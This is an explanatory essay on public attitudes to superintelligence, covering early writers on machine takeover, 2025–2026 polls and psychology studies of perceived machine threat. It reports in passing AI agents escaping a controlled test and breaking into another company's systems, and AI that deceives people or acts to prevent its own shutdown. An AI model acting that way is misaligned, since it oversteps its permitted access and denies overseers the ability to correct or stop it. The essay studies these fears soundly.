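# Would people want an intelligence greater than their own to exist? The fear of losing control to a smarter machine

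## What does it mean to want a greater intelligence to exist?

Superintelligence is the usual name for an AI system that would far exceed the best human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. No system is generally accepted as superintelligent, but several companies are trying to build one. Novelists and philosophers have long asked whether people would want something more intelligent than humans to exist, and the question is now an ordinary topic of conversation. Many people tell pollsters and friends that they would not, often explaining that it could turn on us.

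Someone who gives that reply has answered three questions at once. The first is whether such a being should exist at all, wherever it came from. The second is whether anyone should build it with today's knowledge of how to control it and today's firms and governments in charge. The third is whether the person would want it if they knew it was safe. The answers can differ, since someone might be delighted to hear of a wise and ancient mind on a distant planet but appalled to hear that a company in California planned to build one within months.

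The fear that a superintelligent machine could turn on us is a good reason not to build one while the danger is real, but it gives much less guidance about a machine that could not turn on anybody. Suppose a woman says she does not want a dog because dogs bite, and a friend offers her a gentle old dog with no teeth. Biting was her real objection if she takes it, but if she still declines, she had other reasons, such as the walks, the hair, or liking her house as it is. Similarly, someone who just says "no" to superintelligence could be refusing conditionally, until someone proves the machine safe and controllable, or unconditionally, even with that proof.

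People now discuss the choice between them seriously. In *AI #197*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, noted in early December 2026 that people had at last begun to discuss what to do with a superintelligence that served human purposes. He counted himself among those who would not hand the future over even to such a system.

### The terms

Intelligence here means the ability to reach goals across many kinds of situations. A burglar who plans well is intelligent in this sense, and something can be intelligent without being wise, kind, or even conscious.

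A superintelligence would be like a colleague who drafts contracts better than the best lawyer in the country, reads scans better than the best radiologist, and is just as far ahead at whatever you do for a living. A calculator beats everyone at long division and a chess program beats every grandmaster, but neither is a superintelligence because each is useless outside its speciality. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar, which a system meets if it matches or exceeds human performance across most cognitive tasks. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* points out that no universally agreed technical threshold marks the arrival of superintelligence. This leaves companies a good deal of freedom about when to announce it.

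Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace an AI system whose actions matter to them. It can happen without a revolt. For example, a wholesaler might use one program for its ordering for so many years that all the staff who knew how to do it by hand have retired. The company could still turn the program off, but it would run out of stock within days.

An AI system is aligned when its aims match what the people it serves intend or value, and misaligned when they don't. A satnav that picks a flooded lane to save two minutes is a mild case of misalignment, because it minimises journey time when the driver's aim is to reach the destination.

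Hostility is wanting to harm people for its own sake. Suppose one neighbour poisons your apple tree out of spite, and another kills it by cutting through its roots while laying a drain, without a thought for you or the tree. Only the first is hostile, and the two cases call for different responses. Researchers who worry about AI mostly have the second kind of harm in mind, though the phrase "turn on us" suggests the first. The Singularity Institute, an early research group on the subject, dismissed the resentful robot rebellion as science fiction. It thought the likelier danger was that an AI system might use scarce resources that people need to survive for something else.

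### Greater intelligences that people already live with

People are used to being outthought. A patient relies on an anaesthetist whose calculations the patient cannot check. The employees of a tax authority or an airline together know more than any one of them does, and they carry out plans that no individual could. Machines have been the strongest chess players for decades, and people still play chess and watch other people play it.

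People tolerate these arrangements for reasons that may not apply to a machine with greater general intelligence. Chess programs are narrow, so a player who loses to one can still be better than it at other things, but a generally superior machine would be ahead at those too. An airline takes months to change its policy, which gives customers and regulators time to object, whereas software can act thousands of times before anyone has read the first report. A company can also copy a program almost at once, and every copy has the same aims and faults, while a hospital that needs another anaesthetist waits years for one to train and gets a person with different blind spots.

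The most important difference is probably that a system made wholly of machines would have no human members. When an institution goes wrong, the remedy usually starts with someone inside it who refuses an order or leaks a document, because they have children at the local school or find what is happening disgusting. An anaesthetist likewise cares whether the patient wakes up. The makers of a machine system would have to deliberately build in an equivalent reluctance to do harm, and get it right.

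### Butler, Turing, Wiener and Good

The worry is older than the computer. In June 1863 the future novelist Samuel Butler wrote to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, under the name "Cellarius". In the letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, he applied the new theory of evolution to steam engines and watches and concluded that people were creating their own successors. He argued that people gave machines more power to regulate themselves every year, and that this power would one day do for machines what intellect had done for the human race.

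Butler expected humans to become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and probably to live better for it, since machines would need people to feed and repair them and would have every reason to treat them well. He still called for "war to the death" against every machine, and added that if anyone replied that this was impossible, the reply only proved that the servitude had already begun. It is hard to judge how much of this he meant, and the letter is at least partly a joke. Taken literally, though, it is an unconditional refusal, because Butler would destroy the machines even if they were kind masters. People in the letter lose control by becoming dependent on machines, much as the wholesaler did.

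Butler recalled in a preface to *Erewhon* that he rewrote and enlarged the letter in 1865 for a London paper, and he used the theme again in that novel in 1872. In one of its chapters, *The Book of the Machines*, he quotes an imaginary scholar who fears no machine then in existence but is frightened by how quickly machines are changing. The scholar wants people to halt the process "while we can still check it", even if that means destroying advanced machines that he admits are harmless. He rejects the suggestion that human moral influence will keep machines in order, because he thinks it will never be safe to put much trust in a machine's moral sense.

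In a lecture to a society in Manchester, *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* (Turing, 1951), Alan Turing, a mathematician who helped to found computer science, asked his audience to suppose that thinking machines were possible and to consider the consequences. Such machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so they would soon surpass human powers. At some stage, he said, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", and he referred his listeners to the novel *Erewhon*. In a BBC talk that May, *Can digital computers think?* (Turing, 1951), he said that even if people kept the machines subservient, perhaps by turning off the power at strategic moments, "we should, as a species, feel greatly ...". He compared this to the prospect of being overtaken by the pig or the rat. Scholars still argue over how much irony he intended. The humiliation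 he described would remain even if the machines were safe, so it bears on whether people would want them to exist.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, gave the first detailed account of how control might fail. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) began by rejecting the belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what somebody put in. Programs that learned to play checkers were already beating the people who had written them after ten to twenty hours of play and training. The programs reviewed past games and changed the weight they gave to each feature of the board, so their programmers could no longer foresee their strategy.

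Wiener's argument rested mainly on speed. He granted that people could in principle come to understand any machine they made, but they might do so only long after it had finished its task, just as a driver may react correctly to a wall but too late to avoid hitting it. A switch is therefore not enough, because the operator also needs to know in time when to use it. Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt making bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. A machine trained on war games with badly chosen rules might likewise achieve a victory under those rules that destroys the country. Wiener advised anyone starting a process too fast to interrupt to first make certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they actually want.

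That is the problem of alignment, and no machine in these examples hates anybody. He also compared intelligent machines to a clever Greek slave with a duller Roman master. Owners want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but complete intelligence is incompatible with complete obedience. This comparison is weaker than the bottle factory example because a slave has a life and wishes of his own before he receives any orders, and it still needs to be shown that a machine would have anything similar. The bottle factory example doesn't need that assumption, since the factory ruins its owner by pursuing only the goals he gave it.

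I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes alongside Turing during the war, wanted a machine more intelligent than people to be built. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) told an audience at IBM that a good enough machine could design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race. He said the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Good (1966), a paper that many writers date to 1965, set out the reasoning more fully. It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any man. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first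 such machine would be the last invention people ever had to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, which is more than his premises support. They imply that the machine could improve on human designs, but they don't establish how large each improvement would be or how long it would take, and each step might be harder than the one before. The proviso about docility is also a problem, because people would learn how to control the machine by asking it and would have to trust its answer before they could check it.

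In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat complains that writers who quote the passage usually drop the proviso. They also leave out the paper's opening sentence, where Good wrote that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. Barrat found a biographical note from 1998 in which Good, by then in his eighties, suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". Good now believed that international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he called human beings lemmings. Someone could share that pessimism and still think a docile machine would have been worth having, had people been in less of a hurry to build it.

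### The position in late 2026

There is still no general agreement that Good's machine exists, but the people who run AI companies now talk about it as months or a few years away. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September, it claimed that the model opened the "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). On 21 November a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, with the help of the company's model Claude. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reported two days later that the proof was still under scrutiny. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, took the claimed proof as a sign that superintelligence was close and warned that people might lose control of systems that improve themselves without limit, though ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence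 Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) also quotes him as saying that "this path is not inevitable". These judgements come from people with products to sell, but at least one company has acted on the worry. By the start of December Anthropic had delayed training its next model over concerns about safety and self-improvement, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

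## Do people say they want it?

In polls since 2023, most Americans have said that they do not want anyone to build a superintelligence, or do not want it built yet. The size of that majority depends heavily on which other answers people can choose from, and those in the majority differ on whether proof of safety would change their minds.

### "Never" and "not until it is safe"

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation, released the poll that best separates those two refusals. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette, reports the results. The firm interviewed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. It called superintelligence "superhuman AI", which it defined for respondents as systems that "significantly exceed the best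 human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks".

The firm classed 64% of these adults as "not bought in". They included 30% who said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI and about 34% who would allow it once someone had confirmed that people could control it and make it safe. Another 16% were "bought in", meaning they wanted development to go ahead through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. The firm called the views of a further 16% ambiguous.

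The people who said "never" could have said "only once it is safe", so of everyone polled, they come closest to refusing a smarter machine under any conditions. Some of them may still be willing to accept one that was proven safe, but said "never" because they doubt anyone will ever produce the proof.

The firm also asked about "expert-level AI", which would perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 17% said that nobody should ever develop this, and 40% wanted to wait for proof that it was safe and controllable. For superhuman AI, outright rejection was almost twice as common and the demand for proof slightly less common. The thought of being surpassed may lead some people to reject the machine altogether instead of asking for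 proof that it is safe. But the survey also described superhuman AI in more alarming terms, saying that it could outmanoeuvre human organisations and improve itself.

Respondents then rated possible reasons for and against building it. Two-thirds (66%) accepted the risk of AI systems becoming impossible to control as a good reason not to, and the same share accepted the possible extinction of humanity. The replacement of human decision-making and the concentration of power in whoever creates the technology each got 65%, and the transformation of human society and values got 61%. Support was similar for the two most popular reasons in favour, solving all major scientific challenges (67%) and creating abundance (66%). It was somewhat lower for the other reasons in favour, including ending disease, ageing and death (58%). At least 33% of respondents must have accepted both the scientific benefits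 and the danger of losing control as good reasons, since the two shares add up to 133%.

People thus accept several other objections about as often as loss of control, and some of those would apply even if the machine were proven safe. A perfectly obedient machine could still make its owner far too powerful, or leave everyone else with nothing to decide. But these ratings can't show which objection matters most to anyone, because a person who dislikes the whole idea can agree with every item on the list.

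### The Statement on Superintelligence

In the same month, FLI launched the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the nationalist broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. They call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

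Because both conditions have to hold, neither scientific consensus nor public support would be enough on its own to lift the prohibition. Even if scientists agreed that a machine was safe, the public could withhold consent for any reason, including one that has nothing to do with danger. The signatories don't say how many scientists make a consensus, what share of the public would count as buy-in, or who would measure either.

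The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, called the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a request for adequate safety measures. His description fairly reflects the condition about scientists but leaves out the one about the public. Bengio wrote about what researchers must work out to advance safely towards superintelligence, so he evidently expects that it might be built. The actor Stephen Fry said that a superintelligence would by definition be beyond human understanding and control. If he is right, scientists could never reach a consensus to approve one. The historian Yuval Noah Harari called it "completely unnecessary". The statement's supporters, like the 64%, include people who want superintelligence later and people who may not want it at all.

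Accounts of the polls often omit this distinction. In FLI's announcement, Hardin said that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, which counts the 30% who said "never" as waiting for proof. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, went further and said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He was apparently counting everyone except the 5% who wanted development as quickly as possible. That would include the roughly 11% who were content to let companies carry on through normal business processes, and anyone who was unsure.

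Journalists have also made the opposite mistake. In September 2023 YouGov surveyed 1,118 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that studies AI regulation. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reported that 63% of voters thought regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* described this as a wish to prevent it "from ever being achieved", but wanting regulators to prevent superintelligence today doesn't show what someone would want in fifty years.

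### What people fear

*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that 63% of US adults supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI in 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release. The figure comes from the Sentience Institute's AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) project, which surveyed nationally representative samples. Yet 57% of the 1,099 adults in one 2023 wave agreed that "Humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems". If most people wanted a ban and most expected humanity to keep control, the fear of losing control can't explain all of the support for the ban.

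By the autumn of 2026 people had more reason to be afraid. OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a controlled test and broken into another company's systems, and a researcher had resigned from Anthropic over the danger to humanity. In late September, Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters about AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% believed humans would keep little or no control over it. The 58% is slightly lower than the majorities of 2023, but the questions differ too much to show a trend.

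The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports the same order of worries from a poll published on 18 September. Most people were worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more were worried about people misusing them. Making AI obedient would do little to reassure those who are more afraid of human misuse, since it would also obey people who want to do harm.

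The word "control" also covers more than one fear. In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). One respondent, Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, brought up *The Terminator*, in which "the robots came back and killed everybody", but his main concern was that driverless trucks would take his job. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* ranks job losses second among voters' worries, just behind doubts about whether AI models are reliable, and suggests that the control workers fear losing is over their own careers.

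In mid-October, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked 2,545 adults how likely various harms from AI were. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. On a question closer to the wholesaler's gradual loss of control through dependence, 62% saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI. Only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction.

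Most of the polling on superintelligence is American, but Russians seem to share the worry about control. The magazine Naked Science and the research company Russian Field asked 1,800 Russian adults online, between 3 and 6 November 2026, whether fears that AI could escape human control were mostly justified or mostly exaggerated. According to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026), 59% said justified and 31% said exaggerated. The share who said justified rose with age, from 49% among those under 30 to 68% among those over 60. This question was about the fear, and someone can think it justified and still want a smarter machine to exist.

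### How the wording moves the answer

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, in which support for a ban on more powerful AI depended on the alternative offered. On 10 and 11 June 2026, the institute asked 1,007 likely voters from online panels to make a series of choices between two policies. One was a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. When the alternative was mandatory safety and security standards, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation.

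Support for the ban tripled, but nobody needed to change their mind for this to happen. Many voters evidently prefer standards to a ban and a ban to no regulation, so they pick the ban only when they can't have standards. The 21% is therefore a fair estimate of how many people prefer a ban to the other options, and the 63% shows how many would accept one to avoid having no rules. Two news stories could each quote one of these numbers accurately and leave readers with opposite impressions of support for a ban.

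People agree even more readily with a statement when they hear no alternative. 82% of the same voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, and 8% disagreed. Most of the think tank's forced choices included the strongest objection to the policy, but this statement came with none, and few people seem likely to defend building a machine before knowing how to control it.

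In September 2026, Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill to pause advanced AI development until a regulator exists and to permanently prohibit superintelligence. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68% supported the bill, including 63% of Republicans, and 25% opposed it. These voters had to accept or reject the pause and the prohibition together, with no milder policy to choose, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict the 21%.

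The bill also has an unusual definition of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, covers any system that can match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which most people would call AGI, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Common Dreams summarised the banned systems as ones that surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut them down. A conditional refuser would already reject a machine that resists being shut down, so voters' opposition to such a machine doesn't show whether they would reject a safe one.

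The table puts the main American results side by side.

| What respondents could say | Who asked, and when | Share who said it |
|---|---|---|
| Don't build smarter-than-human AI until companies can demonstrate control | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 82% |
| Pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence | Data for Progress, September 2026, in Common Dreams | 68% |
| Never develop superhuman AI, or develop it only once it is safe | Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | 64% |
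| Ban smarter-than-human AI | AIMS survey, 2023, in Anthis and colleagues | 63% |
| Ban more powerful AI until proven safe, with no regulation as the alternative | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 63% |
| Oppose companies building superintelligent AI | Bryson Gillette, September 2026, in Mousicos | 58% |
| Never develop superhuman AI | Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | 30% |
| Ban more powerful AI until proven safe, with mandatory standards as the alternative | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 21% |

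Answers to questions about extinction depend just as much on wording. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* describes a September 2026 Politico survey, and The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) gives the breakdown. Of the 2,064 adults surveyed, 17% thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Without the moderate group, the total falls to 37%, close to the 33% who told ABC's pollsters that the risk was high. Quinnipiac's 73% is much larger because it includes people who were "somewhat concerned" about something that AI "could potentially" do, and people can be somewhat concerned about an outcome they think is unlikely.

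Questions about the pace of development suggest that most people want caution but not a halt. In a Quinnipiac poll that offered four options, 47% wanted companies to slow the development of powerful AI, and 30% wanted them to stop until someone could evaluate its safety. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults in the days up to 20 September, 55% thought a slowdown would be good and 13% thought it would be bad, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Almost a third were unsure or gave no answer, and polls that push people to choose a side tend to hide that group.

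### How far to trust the answers

Campaigners paid for some of the most quoted polls. FLI released its poll to support the prohibition it wants. The title of the AI Policy Institute's report, *The AI Safety Majority*, states a conclusion. A sponsor can get a helpful result by choosing the question, without inventing any numbers, and the table shows how much that choice affects the result.

Pollsters with no such cause to promote have found similar support for caution. Fox News reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) that eight in ten registered voters favoured careful development to manage the risks, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, researchers at the RAND Corporation, found very strong support for monitoring AI among a representative sample of 2,000 US adults. These surveys are good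 evidence that people want someone to supervise AI companies. They don't show how many people would refuse a superintelligence, because the pollsters asked about pace and oversight. Mainly campaigning groups and research institutes with a special interest in the subject have asked about superintelligence itself.

The description that respondents read beforehand may also influence their answers. Before rating superhuman AI, people in the FLI poll read that many AI researchers believed it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, that its supporters promised enormous benefits, and that its critics warned of extreme risks. The description is reasonably balanced, and without some explanation many respondents would not have known what they were being asked about. But the 30% who said "never" had just read it, and nobody knows how many would say the same unprompted.

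FLI emphasizes the finding that better-informed people are more cautious. Bryson Gillette scored respondents on their knowledge of what current AI can do, and 72% of the high scorers were "not bought in" to superhuman AI, compared with 49% of the low scorers. Respondents scored higher if they knew, among other things, that AI can deceive humans and can act to prevent its own shutdown. Anyone who follows alarming news about AI would do well on those items, so the score partly measures exposure to the arguments for caution. However, people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert made up a disproportionate share of those who were "bought in". They may know more than the rest, or they may just be more confident and more likely to work in the industry.

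Many respondents probably don't hold firm views. In one AIMS wave, 57% agreed that humanity would be able to control powerful AI, and 48% agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction. These figures add up to more than 100%, so some people seem to have agreed with both. Some respondents were probably agreeing with whatever they read, although the two views could be consistent if, for example, two countries went to war with perfectly obedient machines. Blue Rose Research (2026) found similar ambivalence among 6,594 people in March. Although 57% thought that AI was moving too fast, 44% were optimistic about its future development and 41% were pessimistic.

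The belief that AI could kill everyone doesn't seem to affect people's votes much either. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. "Don't care" may be too harsh. A voter who can't pay the rent this month has a good reason to put rent first, and one who thinks neither party would do anything about AI has little reason to vote on it. Still, more voters would probably name AI if a quarter of them firmly believed it would drive humanity extinct.

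Multiple-choice questions can also miss strong feelings. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Institute for Family Studies, reports that when people could comment in their own words, they left dozens of negative comments about AI and very few positive ones. One parent wrote that ChatGPT had turned a teenage daughter against her family. The report concludes that many Americans "hate AI with a visceral passion", though without a formal count of the comments. The parent was angry about an existing product and a particular child, which may be why the anger was so much stronger than most people's feelings about superintelligence.

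### People who say no and use AI anyway

An earlier edition of the same survey, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), found that Americans were using AI more while thinking worse of it. In the FLI poll, 46% used AI tools at least weekly. Economists call the preferences people show through their choices "revealed preferences", and often trust them more than what people say. On that view, someone who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast and then uses a chatbot to plan a holiday has shown what they really want.

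The argument has some force, because ordinary users' money and attention help fund the research they say they oppose. But the products people use are not superintelligent, and someone can want a better spellchecker without wanting superintelligence. A person who gives up chatbots also loses a useful tool without changing what companies build. In the FLI poll, 67% expected someone to develop superhuman AI, whether or not they wanted it themselves. People who think it is coming anyway have little reason to give up the AI products they use now.

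Anthis and colleagues point out that people often want rules that they don't follow voluntarily. Many vote for compulsory recycling although few recycled before it was compulsory, and dieters pay coaches to make them do what they wouldn't do alone. Such people would often choose to have policy follow their opinions rather than their habits. This is a good reply to anyone who treats chatbot use as consent, but opinions on superintelligence may be less settled than a dieter's wish to lose weight.

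Using AI also seems to make only a modest difference to whether people want more regulation of it. In a survey of 1,320 people in June and July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 63% of heavy AI users thought there was too little regulation of AI, compared with 71% of people who didn't use it at all. People may use AI despite disapproving of it because they benefit personally. In the ABC poll, 57% said that AI was bad for society, but 50% said that it was good for them.

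Some people do act on their opposition. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reports that companies cancelled a record number of data centres (the buildings full of computers that run AI) in the first quarter of 2026 amid resistance from local communities. In the ABC poll, 72% opposed a new data centre in their own community. Some of these people may object to the noise and electricity use rather than to superintelligence. The AI Policy Institute found that support for a ban on local data centres dropped from 57% to 38% when voters could instead choose to allow them with safety requirements and job protections. Many objectors would therefore accept a data centre under certain conditions, but nobody has yet been able to make them a similar offer for a superintelligence.

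## Why does a more intelligent being feel like a threat?

People can feel threatened by a machine in two ways. Psychologists call a perceived danger to safety, jobs or resources a "realistic" threat, even when the danger is unlikely. They call a perceived danger to people's values, or to their sense of being special, a "symbolic" or "identity" threat. A taxi driver who expects driverless cars to take his customers feels a realistic threat. A novelist with a secure income may feel a symbolic threat when a program writes a good chapter, because she had thought only a person could.

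The distinction comes from research on prejudice between human groups. Proof that the program was safe would do nothing for the novelist.

### Machines that can disobey

Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, tested whether a robot's independence makes people feel threatened. They showed Americans a video of robots. They told some viewers that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and others that the robots could only follow commands. Those who believed the robots could disobey saw robots in general as a greater threat to safety, jobs, resources and human identity. They also disliked robots more and were more opposed to robotics research.

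The researchers found that both kinds of threat helped account for the dislike and the opposition, though the realistic threats were often the stronger influence. That reaction seems reasonable, since a robot that can ignore an order is harder to stop. But the researchers varied the robots' obedience, not their intelligence, so the result concerns losing control and doesn't show whether people mind a machine being smarter than they are.

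Feeling threatened by AI doesn't always make people want governments to restrict it. Across four experiments, *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) found that people expected more harm from AI with greater autonomy, but were no more likely to support restrictive policies. People who expected more harm did tend to favour more caution, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Perhaps a general distrust of AI produces both attitudes, and reading one description of an autonomous system isn't enough to change that distrust.

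Autonomy can also be attractive. Stapels and Eyssel (2021), in *Robocalypse?*, asked 163 German students to read about VIVA, a companion robot for the home. One version waited for commands, while the other suggested activities and moved around the flat and recharged on its own. Students who read about the more autonomous robot felt more torn about it, although they didn't report a greater mixture of good and bad opinions. The difference in feeling torn was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for each student's general willingness to use new technology. A robot that offers to play music is far from a superintelligence, and students might understandably like the offer.

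### Machines that outperform people

Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016) found in *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat* that whether a machine's superiority felt threatening depended on what the machine looked like, although they had expected superiority to be threatening in itself.

In the study, 311 Americans watched a four-minute documentary-style video that included an interview with a robot. Some viewers saw Geminoid HI-2, an android modelled on its own engineer, with skin, hair and clothes. Others saw NAO, which has a human shape but is obviously a robot. Both spoke the same words in the same voice. Half the viewers heard that the new robots could outperform humans at weight-lifting, tennis, chess and problem-solving, while the rest heard only that the robots could do these things. Everyone then rated how threatening they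 found robots in general, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Robot in the interview | What viewers heard | Threat to jobs, safety and resources | Threat to human uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geminoid, very humanlike | It outperforms humans | 4.88 | 4.56 |
| Geminoid, very humanlike | It can do the tasks | 4.33 | 3.87 |
| NAO, obviously a robot | It outperforms humans | 4.25 | 3.65 |
| NAO, obviously a robot | It can do the tasks | 4.49 | 3.74 |

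Hearing that robots were better than humans made people feel more threatened if they had watched the android, but made no significant difference if they had watched NAO. Support for robotics research followed the same pattern. Among people who heard that the robots outperformed humans, average support was 5.12 out of 10 for those who had watched the android and 5.85 for those who had watched NAO.

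Yogeeswaran and colleagues suggest that people may see a less humanlike robot as a useful tool that somebody controls, however good it is at chess. When an android outperforms people, they can't point to either appearance or ability to set themselves apart from machines. The researchers also mention science fiction as a possible cause. The effects were small, with the combination of appearance and ability accounting for only about 2% of the variation in people's ratings. The study also used just two robots, so some other difference between them, such as how friendly they seemed, might have affected the ratings.

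If the finding holds more widely, it helps explain why people accept calculators and chess programs so easily. It's less clear what it implies for a superintelligence, which might have no body. Such a system wouldn't look human, but it could hold a conversation better than most people can, and that may blur the line between human and machine as much as artificial skin does.

In a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 US adults from October 2025, 64.4% at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology would "make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not" (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*). The survey also found that 59.4% agreed it would cross boundaries that should never be crossed and 65.9% agreed it would allow humanity to push beyond its current limits, so some respondents must have believed both.

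Far fewer people thought that nobody should build it. In the same survey, 26.5% agreed that creating AI is wrong regardless of the potential benefits, and 49.5% disagreed. Agreeing comes close to rejecting AI unconditionally, but the statement was about AI in general, which the survey had illustrated with examples such as self-driving cars and apps that recommend films. Many of those who thought AI would cross a forbidden boundary evidently didn't think this was enough to make it wrong.

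People also raise similar worries unprompted. Francesco Ferrari describes a Japanese project in which 900 people watched videos of humanlike robots in everyday situations and commented freely. Many said that robots would threaten human relationships and identity. Many also feared that someone would use the robots for evil, a worry about misuse that American pollsters keep finding too.

### Machines that seem to have minds

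In 1970 the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people warm to a figure as it becomes more humanlike, but suddenly find it repellent when it is almost human. He called this drop the uncanny valley. Stein and Ohler (2017), in *Venturing into the uncanny valley of mind*, asked whether a mind could have the same effect as a face.

According to Digital Trends, 92 people watched the same virtual reality scene of characters making small talk, after hearing one of four explanations of it. The explanations varied in whether humans or computers controlled the characters and whether the conversation was scripted. People found the scene eeriest when they believed that computers were producing the conversation on their own. Since everyone watched the same scene, the difference came from what they believed was producing the conversation.

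Eeriness isn't quite the same as fear, which a later experiment came closer to measuring. Liebold, Ohler and Stein (2019), in *Stay back, clever thing!*, had 125 people interact in virtual reality with a character that they believed was a fully autonomous system for assessing personality. People's sense of control over the situation and their beliefs about human uniqueness both predicted how threatened they felt. Those who felt more threatened also disliked the system more. These are correlations, so they don't prove that giving people more control would have calmed them. An anxious person might feel both powerless and threatened whatever the machine was like.

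A machine's apparent mind can also affect how dangerous people think it is. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024 about AI with subjective experience, meaning AI that could perceive and feel. Among the public, 59% somewhat or strongly agreed that such systems would be more dangerous to humanity than those without subjective experience, and 14% disagreed. Among researchers, 46% agreed and 25% disagreed. Neither group had a settled view on whether such systems would treat people more morally.

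Feelings might not make a machine more dangerous. A machine that could suffer might resent its treatment, but it might also understand why suffering matters to others. The public may be overlooking this possible sympathy and thinking only of the resentment. A machine that felt nothing could still ruin people, as Wiener's bottle factory ruined its owner.

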